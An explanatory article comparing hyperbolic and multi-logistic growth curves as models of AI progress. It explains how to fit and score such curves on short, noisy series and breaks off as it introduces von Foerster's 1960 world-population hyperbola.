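# Hyperbolic and multi-logistic models of AI progress, and how well each fits the record

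## The curves being compared

Hyperbolic and multi-logistic models are two families of equations that forecasters fit to records of progress in artificial intelligence (AI). These records include counts of notable AI systems, the computing power used to train an AI model, test scores, and the length of the tasks an AI model can finish. A hyperbolic model treats such a record as a single accelerating curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. A multi-logistic model treats it as a series of S-shaped curves, one for each technology, each of which rises and then levels off.

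Both families can fit the same past and still give very different forecasts for the next twenty years. *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement* (2020) models AI systems that improve themselves until the curve becomes infinite, and argues that current exponential trends are fully consistent with this. In *Will the Technological Singularity Come Soon?*, Jin, Ni and colleagues (2025) argue that AI has grown in overlapping waves, and that the third, deep learning (the training of many-layered neural networks), will also fade unless a fundamental innovation starts a fourth. They conclude that a "technological singularity" is unlikely in the foreseeable future.

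Sandberg's *An overview of models of technological singularity* lists nine meanings of "singularity", from accelerating change in general to the arrival of superhuman intelligence. Only the mathematical sense matters for a growth curve. In that sense, a singularity is the finite date at which the equation gives an infinite value, also called the pole.

### Exponential and hyperbolic growth

Each curve follows from a growth law, a rule that gives the speed at which a quantity y changes (dy/dt in symbols) from the level y has already reached. Exponential growth has the simplest rule:

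dy/dt = ky, with solution y = y₀e^(kt)

Here y₀ is the starting level and k is the growth rate. y grows at a speed proportional to its level, so its percentage growth is constant and every doubling takes the same time, ln 2/k, or about 0.69/k. With k = 0.35 a year, y doubles about every two years. The curve is a straight line on a graph with a logarithmic vertical axis.

Raise y to a power above 1 and the growth becomes hyperbolic:

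dy/dt = ky^(1+1/q), with solution y = C/(T − t)^q

T is the pole, and C is the level one unit of time (say, one year) before it. The exponent q controls how suddenly the growth comes. The percentage growth rate at time t is q/(T − t), so with q = 1 it is 10% a year when ten years remain, 20% when five remain and 100% when one remains. With a small q, nearly all the growth comes just before the pole. A large q brings the power 1 + 1/q down towards 1, so the curve is hard to tell from an exponential until the pole is close.

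Sandberg writes the power as a single number, as does Ord (2026) in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. The curve has a pole if the power is above 1 and is exponential if the power is 1. If the power is between 0 and 1, the curve grows faster than a straight line but eventually falls behind every exponential; a power of one half gives quadratic growth. Economists call the exponential a knife-edge case because it requires a power of exactly 1.

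On the plain hyperbola, y = C/(T − t), y doubles each time the time left before the pole halves. With four years left, the next doubling takes two years, the one after takes one year, then half a year, and infinitely many doublings fit into the four years. Ray Solomonoff, an early theorist of AI, reached this sequence in 1985 by imagining AI systems that do the research behind faster computers, so that, as Ord retells it, each doubling of speed halves the wait for the next. For other values of the exponent q, each doubling still takes a fixed fraction of the time left, 1 − 2^(−1/q). That fraction is three quarters when q is 1/2, about 29% when q is 2, and about 7% when q is 10. Each doubling is also shorter than the one before by the same fraction, so the doublings shorten slowly when q is 10.

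Any hyperbola looks exponential over a short stretch far from its pole. Suppose q = 1 and the pole is forty years away. The growth rate is 2.5% a year, and a decade later it is 3.3%. An exponential drawn through the first and last points of that decade would differ from the hyperbola by at most about 1%. The claim that current exponential trends are consistent with a finite-time singularity is therefore true but weak, because a steady trend is equally consistent with no pole at all.

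Hardly anyone expects y to actually reach infinity. Ord is not sure that anybody in the field does, and Sandberg thinks a pole probably means that some other process will take over before that date. Someone who fits a hyperbola is claiming only that it describes a substantial part of the record better than an equally simple curve does. That part may span only a few years and still cover an enormous range of y.

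Shrinking doubling times do not establish a pole either, because they define superexponential growth, a wider class that includes the hyperbola. Ord points to the growth law dy/dt = y ln y, which gives a double exponential, meaning that the logarithm of y itself grows exponentially. If y takes two years to go from 2 to 4, the next doublings take about 1.2, 0.8 and 0.6 years. The hyperbola's doubling times of 2, 1 and 0.5 years look similar, but the double exponential's times add up without limit, so y stays finite at every date. Ray Kurzweil, the futurist whom most readers associate with the singularity, favoured this form. He found it hard to see how a finite world could yield infinite knowledge.

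Jin and colleagues equate the singularity view with exponential growth. That is a loose match, because an exponential has no pole (a finite time at which it becomes infinite). Evidence that a record departs from an exponential does not establish whether growth is slower or faster than exponential.

### Logistic and multi-logistic growth

The logistic curve adds a brake to the exponential:

dy/dt = ky(1 − y/K), with solution y = K/(1 + e^(−(t − m)/w))

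K is the ceiling. The bracket in the growth law is the share of the ceiling still unfilled, so growth is nearly exponential while y is small and slows to zero as y approaches K. The midpoint m is the date at which y reaches half its ceiling and climbs fastest. The width w equals 1/k, and a larger w stretches the curve over a longer time. *Moore's Law revisited through Intel chip density* (Burg and Ausubel, 2021) instead uses a "characteristic time", the time from 10% to 90% of the ceiling, which equals ln 81 (about 4.4) times w. A technology with a width of two years starts out doubling every 1.4 years and takes nearly nine years to go from 10% to 90% of its ceiling.

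Sandberg sets out one argument for expecting an S-curve in knowledge or technology. It assumes that the stock of useful facts about nature is finite, so each discovery leaves fewer to find and the search gets harder. S-curves were the most common growth curves in the studies that *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024) reviewed. The two most popular versions are the logistic curve and the Gompertz curve, a lopsided S that grows fastest before it reaches the halfway level.

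A logistic curve's percentage growth rate, k(1 − y/K), falls from the start, so the curve's doubling time can only lengthen. A single logistic therefore cannot account for a stretch of superexponential growth.

The fall is hard to see at first. The ratio of the logistic to the exponential it started on, which it would have followed with no ceiling, is exactly 1 − y/K. The logistic is therefore 1% below the exponential at 1% of its ceiling, 10% below at 10%, and a factor of two below at half. If the measurements scatter by 20% either way, the gap does not exceed the scatter until the quantity reaches a fifth of its ceiling. If they scatter by a factor of two, it does not do so until the midpoint. The curve also goes from 10% to 50% of its ceiling fairly quickly, in 2.2 widths, during which the original exponential would have doubled just over three times. In practice the bend shows up later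 still, because an analyst has to estimate the original exponential's growth rate from the same points, and a slightly lower estimate hides part of the gap.

A multi-logistic model adds several such curves together:

y = a₀ + Σ aᵢ/(1 + e^(−(t − mᵢ)/wᵢ))

The constant a₀ is the starting level. Wave i has its own ceiling aᵢ (the amount it contributes to the total), midpoint mᵢ and width wᵢ. Perrin Meyer worked out the two-wave case, bi-logistic growth, in 1994. Meyer, Jason Yung and Jesse Ausubel extended the method in 1999 as Loglet analysis, a name that combines "logistic" and "wavelet".

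Jin and colleagues divide each wave into four stages, in which a new technology emerges, grows, matures and saturates. The boundaries are the midpoint and the points one and two standard deviations on either side of it, with a standard deviation equal to about 1.8 widths. Emergence runs from roughly 3% to 14% of the ceiling, growth from 14% to 50%, maturity from 50% to 86% and saturation from 86% to 97%. They also use the slope of the whole sum, which rises and falls with each wave, to gauge how heated AI development is in a given year.

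A multi-logistic curve is very flexible because each wave adds three parameters. A three-wave model has ten, including a₀, compared with two for an exponential and three for a hyperbola. *Approximation of the Gompertz function with a multilogistic function* (2024) uses three logistic curves to approximate an exact Gompertz curve, which is a single smooth S with no separate waves behind it. A good multi-logistic fit is therefore weak evidence on its own that three technologies came and went. Evidence for the waves has to come from outside the curve, such as a known invention around the date each one begins. Burg and Ausubel acknowledge that such models describe a pattern of improvement without explaining its mechanism.

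A sum of finitely many logistic curves always levels off at a₀ plus the sum of the ceilings. Extending a three-wave fit will therefore produce a plateau whatever the data look like, because the equation contains no fourth wave. The data affect how high the plateau is and when it comes.

### From S-curves to an exponential or a hyperbola

Growth made up of many S-curves can still be exponential or hyperbolic overall. *The real cost of sequencing*, a 2016 article on genomic data, describes the decades of roughly exponential progress in computing hardware as many S-curves on top of one another, each from a different innovation. Kurzweil, who argues that progress accelerates, similarly describes one method driving growth until it exhausts its potential and a new one takes over. In 1975 François Meyer and Jacques Vallée argued that progress in power, speed, manufacturing and other fields had been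 superexponential, probably hyperbolic, and that the hyperbola consisted of smaller logistic curves for individual technologies.

Which envelope emerges, meaning the smooth curve that runs through the successive plateaus, depends on the size and timing of the steps. Suppose each new S-curve multiplies the level by r and a new one arrives every D years. After n arrivals nD years have passed and the level is rⁿ times what it was, so

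y = y₀r^(t/D)

and the envelope is exponential. Tenfold steps every ten years amount to a doubling every three years, even though each technology along the way stalls.

Now let each interval be a fraction s of the last. The waits are D, sD, s²D and so on, and they add up to D/(1 − s). Infinitely many S-curves fit in before that date, which is the pole T. After n arrivals the time left has shrunk to sⁿT while the level has grown to rⁿ times its start. Eliminating n gives

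y = C/(T − t)^q, with q = ln r / ln(1/s)

With r = 2 and s = 1/2, the level doubles and the waiting time halves at each step, as in Solomonoff's sequence. The exponent q is then 1, and the envelope is the plain hyperbola. If the intervals shrink more slowly, the curve is much closer to an exponential. For example, when each step is tenfold and each interval is a fifth shorter than the last, q is about 10. If the first of those intervals is ten years, the pole is fifty years after it begins.

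There are few arrivals with which to tell these cases apart. New curves arrive in years 10, 18 and 24 if each interval is a fifth shorter than the last, and in years 10, 20 and 30 if the intervals are fixed. Jin and colleagues divide the history of AI into three waves, which leaves only two gaps between midpoints to compare. A shorter second gap would suggest that the pace is quickening, but two gaps can't show that the next will shrink in the same proportion.

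In a 2007 model of city growth by Luís Bettencourt and colleagues, which Sandberg summarises, the growth process itself produces such a cascade. Larger cities innovate more per head, so growth follows a power law with an exponent β above 1 until the city reaches a resource limit and faces collapse. An innovation then resets the limit and starts a new cycle. The time between cycles is inversely proportional to the city's size raised to the power β − 1. If each cycle multiplies the size by r, each interval is r^(−(β−1)) times the last, and the formula above gives q = 1/(β − 1), the same exponent that the growth law would produce without interruptions. The crises therefore interrupt the hyperbola but don't change its overall course, provided that innovations keep arriving at ever shorter intervals.

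A plain hyperbola can also arise from logistic growth towards a rising ceiling. Francis Heylighen's *Accelerating Socio-Technological Evolution* (2007) relies on a feedback in which population grows logistically towards a ceiling set by technology, and technology improves in proportion to the number of people and to the technology they already have. Neither process is hyperbolic alone, but together they produce a plain hyperbola, with population always at a constant fraction of the ceiling. The world-population curve that Heinz von Foerster and colleagues published in 1960 has the same form. Heylighen calls hyperbolic growth unsustainable for population but expects technology to follow it.

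The pole in the cascade argument is also easy to remove. Ord studies feedback loops in which each generation of AI helps to build the next, and proves that a pole requires the times around the loop to add up to a finite total and the level to grow without bound. If the loop time never falls below some minimum, there is no pole, however large the steps become. In the cascade of S-curves, the hyperbola turns into a fast exponential once the intervals reach such a minimum. Even intervals that shrink toward zero may not produce a pole. If they follow the proportions 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, their sum has no limit, and steps of constant ratio trace out a double exponential. Conversely, if the intervals halve each time, even adding a fixed amount per step produces a pole, though the level follows a much slower curve than a hyperbola.

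The S-curves must also have the right widths. If they arrive at fixed intervals, each new one must start out growing faster than the envelope, or future ones would already dominate the present. If the intervals shrink, as in a hyperbolic cascade, the S-curves must also narrow at the same pace, so each technology has to mature faster than its predecessor as well as arrive sooner.

So two forecasters can agree that every AI technology saturates and that progress has accelerated so far, yet one can expect a hyperbola and the other a plateau. They disagree about whether more logistic curves will follow, how large they will be and how soon they will arrive. A fit to past data gives only indirect evidence on those questions.

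### The scale of measurement

Which curve fits best also depends on what y measures. Ord gives the example of chess programs, whose Elo ratings, the standard measure of playing strength, have risen roughly along a straight line. But a rating is the logarithm of a more basic strength, which determines the odds of beating a given opponent, and that strength has grown exponentially. Both descriptions are correct, and nobody has shown that either scale is the true one.

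Taking the logarithm of a hyperbola changes it drastically. If y has a pole, log y has one on the same date, since neither can grow without bound unless the other does. The path there is different. A forecaster who reports a "hyperbolic" trend may have fitted the quantity itself or its logarithm, and the two claims are far apart. Let both curves start at 10 with four years left:

| Years left to the pole | Level y, if y is a hyperbola | Level y, if log₁₀ y is a hyperbola |
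|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 20 | 100 |
| 1 | 40 | 10,000 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 100 million |
| 0.25 | 160 | 10 million billion |

When the time left halves, the raw hyperbola doubles y and the logarithmic one squares it. The logarithmic curve's growth law, in the right-hand column, is proportional to y(log y)², and Ord points out that such a curve eventually outgrows every hyperbola in y. A cascade of S-curves with halving intervals would produce this curve only if each wave squared the level that the last one reached.

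Changing the scale can remove superexponential growth, but not a pole. If y is a plain hyperbola, its doubling times shrink, but log y rises at first at a modest and nearly steady pace. A logistic curve also loses its S shape on a logarithmic axis, where, as Burg and Ausubel note, it starts as a straight line and then bends over to a flat one.

Percentage scores are also difficult to interpret because they cannot pass 100%, so slower growth in a score is not evidence that ability is improving more slowly. Suppose a model's odds of answering a test question correctly start at 1 to 8 and double every year. Its scores in successive years are 11%, 20%, 33%, 50%, 67%, 80% and 89%. These scores follow a logistic curve exactly, with its midpoint in the fourth year, even though the odds kept doubling every year.

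The opposite illusion is also possible. Ord compares a system's reliability with its mean time between failures. If a system fails on 4% of its tasks and that rate falls by one percentage point a year, the average number of tasks per failure is 25 now, 50 after two years, 100 after three and 200 after three and a half. It reaches infinity after four. This is the plain hyperbola again, including its pole, but at the pole the system merely stops making mistakes on tasks of that kind. Ord borrows a term from physics and calls such cases coordinate singularities, meaning that they come from the choice of measure.

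He places the time horizon partly in this class. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, defines a model's time horizon as the length of task, measured by how long skilled humans take, that the model completes with a stated probability, usually 50%. A model with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable on the kinds of task in METR's collection, at any length. It could still learn poorly from few examples or lack skills the tasks don't require, so even a real pole in the time horizon would not be a date at which intelligence becomes infinite.

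## How to choose between growth curves on a short series

An invented series of nine yearly values runs 11, 9, 14, 18, 17, 25, 19, 24 and 31. The values nearly triple in eight years and scatter by about 15% around any smooth curve fitted to them. An exponential, a plain hyperbola (with q fixed at 1) and a logistic curve all pass through the middle of the values, then diverge within three years of the last one.

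| Curve | Free parameters | Typical error | Year 9 (actual value 31) | Year 10 | Year 11 | Year 12 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 3 | 14.5% | 28 | 31 | 33 | 36 | ceiling of 51 |
| Exponential | 2 | 14.8% | 30 | 34 | 39 | 45 | doubles every 5.2 years |
| Hyperbola | 2 | 16.3% | 31 | 41 | 57 | 96 | pole at year 13.5 |

A tenth value would probably not be enough to choose between the three curves, because the data are so scattered. The hyperbola is the easiest to test, because by year 11 it is nearly 50% higher than the exponential. The exponential and the logistic are still within 25% of each other in year 12.

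### The error to minimise

Fitting a curve means choosing the parameters that make its total error as small as possible. The usual total is the residual sum of squares (RSS), where a residual is the gap between a data point and the curve. An analyst can measure the gaps on the raw values or on their logarithms:

raw: RSS = Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)²

logarithmic: RSS = Σ(ln yᵢ − ln ŷᵢ)²

Here yᵢ is a data point and ŷᵢ is the curve's value at the same date. Suppose a quantity doubles every year and every measurement is off by 10%. The raw error then doubles each year and its square quadruples, so the last point supplies three quarters of the total squared error and the last two supply 94%. A raw fit to such a series therefore mostly fits its last two or three points. In a fit to logarithms, a 10% error counts the same in every year.

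The fits in the table above use the logarithms of the data. Fitting a hyperbola to the raw values of the same data moves its pole from year 13.5 to year 14.1 and lowers its forecast for year 12 from 96 to 74.

The right scale depends on how the errors vary with the size of the measurement. A logarithmic scale suits errors that are proportional to the measurement, as they often are when a quantity spans several orders of magnitude. It works poorly for small counts, because going from one notable AI system in a year to two carries as much weight as going from 50 to 100, and a count of zero has no logarithm.

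An analyst needs to fit and score competing curves on the same scale, whichever scale that is. A scale mismatch invalidated one online comparison of exponential and hyperbolic fits to METR's time horizons.

### Scores that charge for parameters

The most familiar score is R², the share of the variation in the data that the curve accounts for:

R² = 1 − RSS/TSS

TSS is the sum of squared gaps between the data and their own average. R² takes no account of how many parameters a curve has, so adding a wave to a multi-logistic model can only raise it. Three other scores add a penalty, and for all three a lower value is better:

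AIC = n ln(RSS/n) + 2K

AICc = AIC + 2K(K + 1)/(n − K − 1)

BIC = n ln(RSS/n) + K ln n

n is the number of data points. K is the number of parameters plus one, because the size of the scatter is also an estimate. AIC, the Akaike information criterion, estimates how much information an analyst loses by using the curve in place of the real process, relative to the other candidates. AICc corrects it for small samples. BIC, the Bayesian information criterion, approximates a Bayesian comparison of the models and charges more than AIC for each parameter once there are eight or more points.

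The small-sample correction matters enormously for multi-logistic models. A three-wave curve has nine parameters if its starting level is fixed at zero, so K is 10, against 3 for an exponential. The penalties differ as follows, and the better fit of the three waves has to make up the difference:

| Score | Extra penalty at 15 points | RSS must shrink by a factor of | Extra penalty at 60 points | RSS must shrink by a factor of |
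|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIC | 14.0 | 2.5 | 14.0 | 1.3 |
| BIC | 19.0 | 3.5 | 28.7 | 1.6 |
| AICc | 66.8 | 86 | 18.1 | 1.4 |

With 15 points, three waves score better under plain AIC if they cut the squared error by a little over 60%, which a curve with nine adjustable parameters can easily do when the data are noisy. Under AICc, the squared error has to fall by a factor of 86. At 60 points the two scores nearly agree. Burnham and Anderson (2004), in *Multimodel Inference*, call the use of AIC where AICc belongs a pervasive mistake. They recommend AICc unless there are more than about 40 data points for each unit of K in the largest model, which is about 400 points for the three-wave curve.

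The level of an AIC score means nothing by itself. Only the gap Δ between a model and the best-scoring one does, and it converts into a relative likelihood:

relative likelihood = e^(−Δ/2)

An AIC gap of 0.3 gives a relative likelihood of 0.86. With only two candidates, that means weights of 54% and 46%, which is only weak evidence for the better one. A gap of 10 gives 0.0067, or odds of about 150 to 1. Burnham and Anderson's rule of thumb is that a model within 2 of the best has substantial support, one between 4 and 7 behind has considerably less, and one more than 10 behind has essentially none. The best candidate has a gap of zero even if all the curves fit badly, so the analyst also has to check whether the residuals look random.

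For the nine invented values the scores come out like this:

| Curve | R² (on logarithms) | AIC gap | BIC gap | AICc gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 0.85 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Hyperbola | 0.81 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Logistic | 0.85 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 6.9 |

The logistic has the smallest errors but the worst AICc. Nearly all of its 6.9-point gap comes from the penalty for a third parameter when there are only nine data points. These data give no reason to estimate a ceiling, but the gap is not evidence that the quantity has none.

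The hyperbola's respectable score also depends on fixing q at 1. The nine values bend very slightly downwards on a logarithmic scale, so if q were free, the fit would move the pole further away until the curve became an exponential.

Mismatched error scales can also badly distort a comparison of AIC scores. The hyperbola has an AIC of −27 when fitted to logarithms and +24 when fitted to raw values, but these scores are in different units, so the 51-point gap is not evidence that the first fit is better. Adding 2Σ ln yᵢ, which is 51.5 here, to the logarithmic score puts both in the same units and shrinks the gap to less than 1. McLaughlin's lecture notes, *Appropriate Model Selection*, list comparing AIC across different response variables among the standard mistakes, along with miscounting K.

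Burnham and Anderson prefer to keep all the models, weighted by their relative likelihoods, rather than choose one. Averaging the forecasts works awkwardly when one of the models has a pole. The AICc weights here are 69% for the exponential, 28% for the hyperbola and 2% for the logistic, which gives an average forecast of 59 for year 12, far from any of the three individual forecasts. The average goes to infinity as the hyperbola approaches its pole at year 13.5, however small its weight is. It is more useful to report a median, or the three forecasts side by side with their weights.

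### Why a high R² says little

Spiess and Neumeyer (2010), in *An evaluation of R2 as an inadequate measure for nonlinear models*, tested how well scores such as AICc and R² identify an S-curve when the true curve is known. They took 26 points from one S-shaped curve, added random noise 2,000 times at each of six noise levels, and fitted nine S-shaped curves to every data set. At one low noise level, the true curve scored 78 AICc points better than a rival with the same number of parameters, which means odds of more than 10¹⁶ to 1 in its favor. R², adjusted for the number of parameters, was 0.99998 for the true curve and 0.99958 for the rival.

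At that noise level, adjusted R² identified the true curve in 43% of the runs, while AICc and BIC each identified it in over 80%. When the noise rose to 4% of the data's range, the success rate fell to 35% for adjusted R² and to about half for AICc and BIC. The series were fairly long and covered a complete S-curve, so a score computed on half a curve with more scatter should be trusted even less.

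Multi-wave curves have the same problem. Hau, Amorim and Bergamin Filho (1993) fitted ten functions to epidemics of sugarcane smut, a plant disease that spreads in two waves. Four were sums of two simple growth curves, six were single equations with extra parameters, and all ten had a high R².

Cumulative totals make the problem worse, because a running total smooths away most of the noise and can only rise. The nine invented values have running totals of 11, 20, 34, 52, 69, 94, 113, 137 and 168. A straight line has an R² of 0.84 on the yearly values and 0.98 on the totals. But a straight line is the wrong shape for the totals, since it would mean that the yearly values had not grown. A parabola has an R² of 0.999 on the totals.

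A running total also breaks an assumption behind all the formulas above, that each point's error is independent of the last. If the count for year 3 is 5 too high, that error carries into every later total. The fit then looks far more certain than it is. King, Domenech de Cellès and colleagues (2015), in *Avoidable errors in the modelling of outbreaks of emerging pathogens*, measured the effect by simulating epidemics with a known reproduction number (how many people each case infects at the start). They generated 500 outbreaks at each of three noise levels and fitted an epidemic model to the weekly counts and to the cumulative ones. The average estimate was about right with both kinds of data, but the 99% confidence intervals from the cumulative counts contained the true value only about 25% of the time.

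Models of the 2014 Ebola outbreak in West Africa show the same pattern. *Mathematical modeling of the West Africa Ebola epidemic*, a review, found that confidence intervals were about 85% narrower at the median for models fitted to cumulative counts than for those fitted to non-cumulative counts. King and colleagues advise never fitting models to cumulative data.

Yearly increments are noisier than totals, but they separate the curves better. The increments of an exponential are another exponential with the same growth rate. The increments of a hyperbola with exponent q are roughly a steeper hyperbola with the same pole and exponent q + 1. The increments of a logistic curve rise to a peak at the midpoint and then fall, so a bend that is barely visible in the total shows up as a decline in the increments.

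Modis (2007), in *Strengths and weaknesses of S-curves*, argues that choosing between yearly and cumulative figures partly means claiming which of them has a ceiling. Sales of a single product eventually fill a market, so their cumulative total levels off and yearly sales fall to zero. If the internet stops growing, its size levels off but doesn't fall to zero. Modis fitted Microsoft's revenue both ways and got dramatically different forecasts. That is a good reason to state which quantity is expected to level off, but the errors in a running total are still not independent. An analyst who believes that the total follows a logistic curve can still estimate that curve from its yearly increments.

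### Bootstrapping

A fitted pole or ceiling needs an error range, but most of these curves have no simple formula for one, so the analyst can estimate it by bootstrapping. The analyst fits the curve, collects the residuals, and builds an artificial series by adding residuals drawn at random (with repeats allowed) to the fitted values. The analyst then fits the curve to the artificial series, records the pole or ceiling, and repeats the resampling and refitting a few thousand times. The middle 95% of the results serves as the range. A common variant draws whole data points at random instead of residuals. If neighbouring errors are correlated, the analyst has to draw them in blocks, or the range will be too narrow.

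Some of the resampled series will have no finite pole or no ceiling, and the fitting program may then stop with an error or return an absurd number. Those runs should be included in the reported results. If 30% of the resampled series have no ceiling, that is the bootstrap's most important finding, and an analyst who deletes the failed runs will report a narrow range for a ceiling that may not exist. Each multi-logistic fit also needs several starting points, because the program can settle on a good set of waves and miss a better one.

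A bootstrap also assumes that the chosen family of curves is correct. For the exponential, a standard formula gives a 95% range of 30 to 65 for the trend in year 12. The hyperbola fits the nine points nearly as well, but its forecast of 96 is well above that range. The range includes uncertainty about the growth rate but not about whether the growth is exponential, which is often the larger uncertainty on a short series.

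### Testing on later data

The most direct way to test a curve's forecasts is to fit it to part of the record and compare its predictions with the rest. Ordinary cross-validation, which leaves out one point at a time and predicts it from all the others, is too easy a test here. A missing point in the middle is easy to estimate from its neighbours on both sides, so every curve in the table would pass.

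Expanding-window cross-validation tests each curve only on years later than those used to fit it. The analyst might fit each curve to the first six years, forecast the next three, and record the errors, then repeat this with the first seven years, the first eight, and so on until the forecasts reach the end of the series. The analyst then chooses the curve with the smallest average forecast error. The method doesn't need a separate penalty for extra parameters, because superfluous parameters tend to make forecasts worse.

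The first window of the invented series shows what the test can catch. On the first six values (11, 9, 14, 18, 17 and 25) the hyperbola fits better than the exponential, with an RSS of 0.102 against 0.110. The six values curve slightly upwards, so the best logistic has no ceiling and coincides with the exponential. Then come the forecasts:

| Year | Actual value | Exponential forecast | Hyperbola forecast |
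|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 19 | 28 | 34 |
| 8 | 24 | 33 | 58 |
| 9 | 31 | 40 | 186 |

The hyperbola fits the in-sample data better than the exponential, but its forecast for year 9 is six times too high. A high value in year 6 pulled its pole to within half a year of year 9, and small errors in the fit become very large forecast errors near a pole. The exponential's forecasts are also too high in all three years, but only by 28% in year 9.

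Even a careful test allows very few trials on a short series. With nine annual values, a minimum window of six and a three-year forecast, there is exactly one. A longer series allows more, but they share most of their data, so ten overlapping windows provide much less evidence than ten independent forecasts. The trials also all come from the same era, so accurate forecasts during a period of steady growth don't show that a curve can predict when that growth will end.

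### The cost of looking first

AIC and similar criteria assume that the analyst chose the candidate curves before seeing the data. In practice, people plot the series, notice a kink around some date, and then fit a model with a break there. That date is an adjustable parameter, even if the published equation shows it as a constant.

Counting the break date as one ordinary parameter is sometimes not enough. *Akaike information criterion for segmented regression models* (2025) derives the correct AIC penalty for a series split into segments. If the fitted curve bends at the break but stays connected, the date adds 2 to the penalty, like any other parameter. If the curve jumps there, the date adds 6. An exponential that jumps to a new level and a new growth rate at an unknown date therefore has to improve the fit by 10 points over a single exponential, 4 for the new level and growth rate and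 6 for the date. With the usual penalty of 2 for the date, the threshold would be only 6.

Choosing the number of breaks is even harder. *The Multiple Change-in-Gaussian-Mean Problem* (2024) studies series whose average level shifts from time to time, and finds that AIC's penalty is too light to reliably identify the true number of shifts, even with unlimited data. One alternative is a modified version of BIC with a heavier penalty. These exact penalties should not be carried over to multi-logistic models, whose waves are smooth. But choosing the number of waves is a similar problem, and an analyst who uses AIC for it should expect to find too many.

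Trying more models raises the chance that one will look better by luck, and the penalties in the formulas don't correct for this. On a long series, adding one useless parameter to a model improves the AIC about 16% of the time. If an analyst tries ten unrelated useless additions and reports the best, the chance that at least one improves the AIC is 82%. Burnham and Anderson recommend a short list of candidates with a scientific reason for each, and they report having seen people fit more than a million models to samples of 60 to 200. Analysts of AI trends compare far fewer models (the research organisation Epoch AI compared eight curves for its capabilities index), but their series are often shorter too.

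Held-out data can also stop being an independent test. If an analyst tests a dozen curves against the last three years of data and keeps the one that does best, those years have become part of the fit. Only values that arrive after publication completely avoid this problem.

### Estimating a ceiling before the midpoint

A logistic curve's ceiling is hard to estimate early because it must be extrapolated from data far below it. The percentage growth rate is k(1 − y/K), where K is again the ceiling. Plotted against the level y, this rate is a straight line that falls from k to zero at the ceiling. Estimating the ceiling therefore means extending that line from the last data point down to zero.

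Suppose the record stops at 20% of the ceiling. The growth rate has fallen from k to 0.8k, and the ceiling is five times the last value. If the analyst measures the final growth rate as 0.9k, the estimated ceiling is ten times the last value. If the measurement is 0.7k, the estimate is 3.3 times. The same errors change the estimate much less at the midpoint, where the true growth rate is 0.5k and the ceiling is twice the last value. Measurements of 0.6k and 0.4k give ceilings of 2.5 and 1.7 times the last value, an error of roughly 20% either way.

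In 1994, Alain Debecker and Theodore Modis estimated the uncertainty of logistic fits by fitting some 35,000 S-curves to simulated data with random noise. Their rule of thumb, from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, is that if the data cover at least half of the curve and each point is accurate to better than 10%, the ceiling is uncertain by less than 20%, with 90% confidence. (Modis later quoted the same margin with 95% confidence.) The ceiling is much less certain when the data cover only the first 20% of the curve. In a plot from the 1994 study, reproduced in *Poorly known aspects of flattening the curve of COVID-19* (Debecker and Modis, 2020), a growth parameter 10% lower can go with a ceiling twice as high.

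The rule is of limited use to a forecaster because it assumes that the process is logistic, and because a forecaster must already know the ceiling to tell whether the data cover half the curve. On the invented series, the best logistic puts the last point at 56% of its ceiling of 51, which seems to satisfy the first condition. But a logistic with a ceiling of 37 also fits the nine values slightly better than the exponential, which has no ceiling, and the fits are close enough that the data are compatible with either nearly finished or unlimited growth.

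Logistic fits also tend to underestimate the ceiling. Modis, who estimates that he has fitted between 15,000 and 20,000 logistic curves to real series, warns that fitting programs tend to flatten the curve as early and as low as the procedure allows, and that noise makes this worse. He compensates by trying several weightings of the data points and keeping the one that gives the highest ceiling. Even so, his forecast of the number of American Nobel laureates was 18% too low after ten years, which he considers within the expected error. His remedy may well reduce the bias, but it also lets the forecaster choose among answers after seeing them, and no confidence interval accounts for that choice.

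Fitting a series with more than one wave has been tested on the 2003 SARS outbreak in Toronto, which came in two phases. *Real-time Forecast of Multiphase Outbreak* fits a multi-stage version of the Richards curve, a logistic with an extra parameter that makes it lopsided. The fit could detect the outbreak's three turning points only five to ten days after they happened. The second phase began to slow around 24 May. With data up to 25 May, the estimated ceiling was 223 cases, with an interval of 200 to 247. Four days later the estimate was 271, and by 6 June it had settled at 249. This was two cases above the first interval, even though the data used for that interval had already reached the turning point.

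Before the turning point, it can be uncertain whether a ceiling is in reach. Castro, Ares and colleagues (2020), in *Predictability*, modelled the first wave of COVID-19 in Spain with an equation in which lockdown moves healthy people to where infection can't reach them. They fitted it to daily cases up to 29 March 2020, when growth had visibly slowed. The model fit the past well, but its 95% range for the future ran from a curve that flattens to one that keeps growing exponentially. It gave a 26% chance that the measures then in force would produce a peak. The peak came around 18 April, but this doesn't refute the forecast, because the government had tightened the lockdown on 30 March.

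Their explanation applies to growth curves generally. In the model, a lockdown always bends the curve, but the bend can lead either to a decline or to a second exponential with a lower growth rate, and the two look the same for a long time. Similarly, a slowdown in a record of AI progress could be the upper half of a logistic curve or a change to a slower exponential with no ceiling nearby.

Better measurements would be of limited help. Castro and colleagues repeated the exercise on complete, noise-free data generated from the model itself, and the range of possible futures was still wide. More days of data did not always narrow it.

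## World population and lists of historical milestones

The hyperbolic model of the singularity comes from two kinds of record that contain nothing about AI. One consists of estimates of world population over the past 2,000 years. The other consists of lists, compiled by several people, of the major turning points since the galaxy formed. The best-known hyperbolas for these records have poles between 2026 and 2029. The population curve is more instructive because it was published in 1960 and can be compared with more than six decades of later data.

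### World population

Heinz von Foerster, a pioneer of cybernetics at the University of Illinois, and his colleagues Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot collected 24 population estimates dating from the time of Christ to 1958. Models of animal populations usually assumed that crowding slows growth, which produces a logistic curve. Von Foerster and his colleagues argued that humans are different because they communicate and form coalitions, so a larger population may cope better with its environment and grow faster. They made the percentage growth rate rise as a power of the population, which is the hyperbolic growth law, and estimated the exponent from the data:

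N = 1.79 × 10¹¹/(2026.87 − t)^0.99

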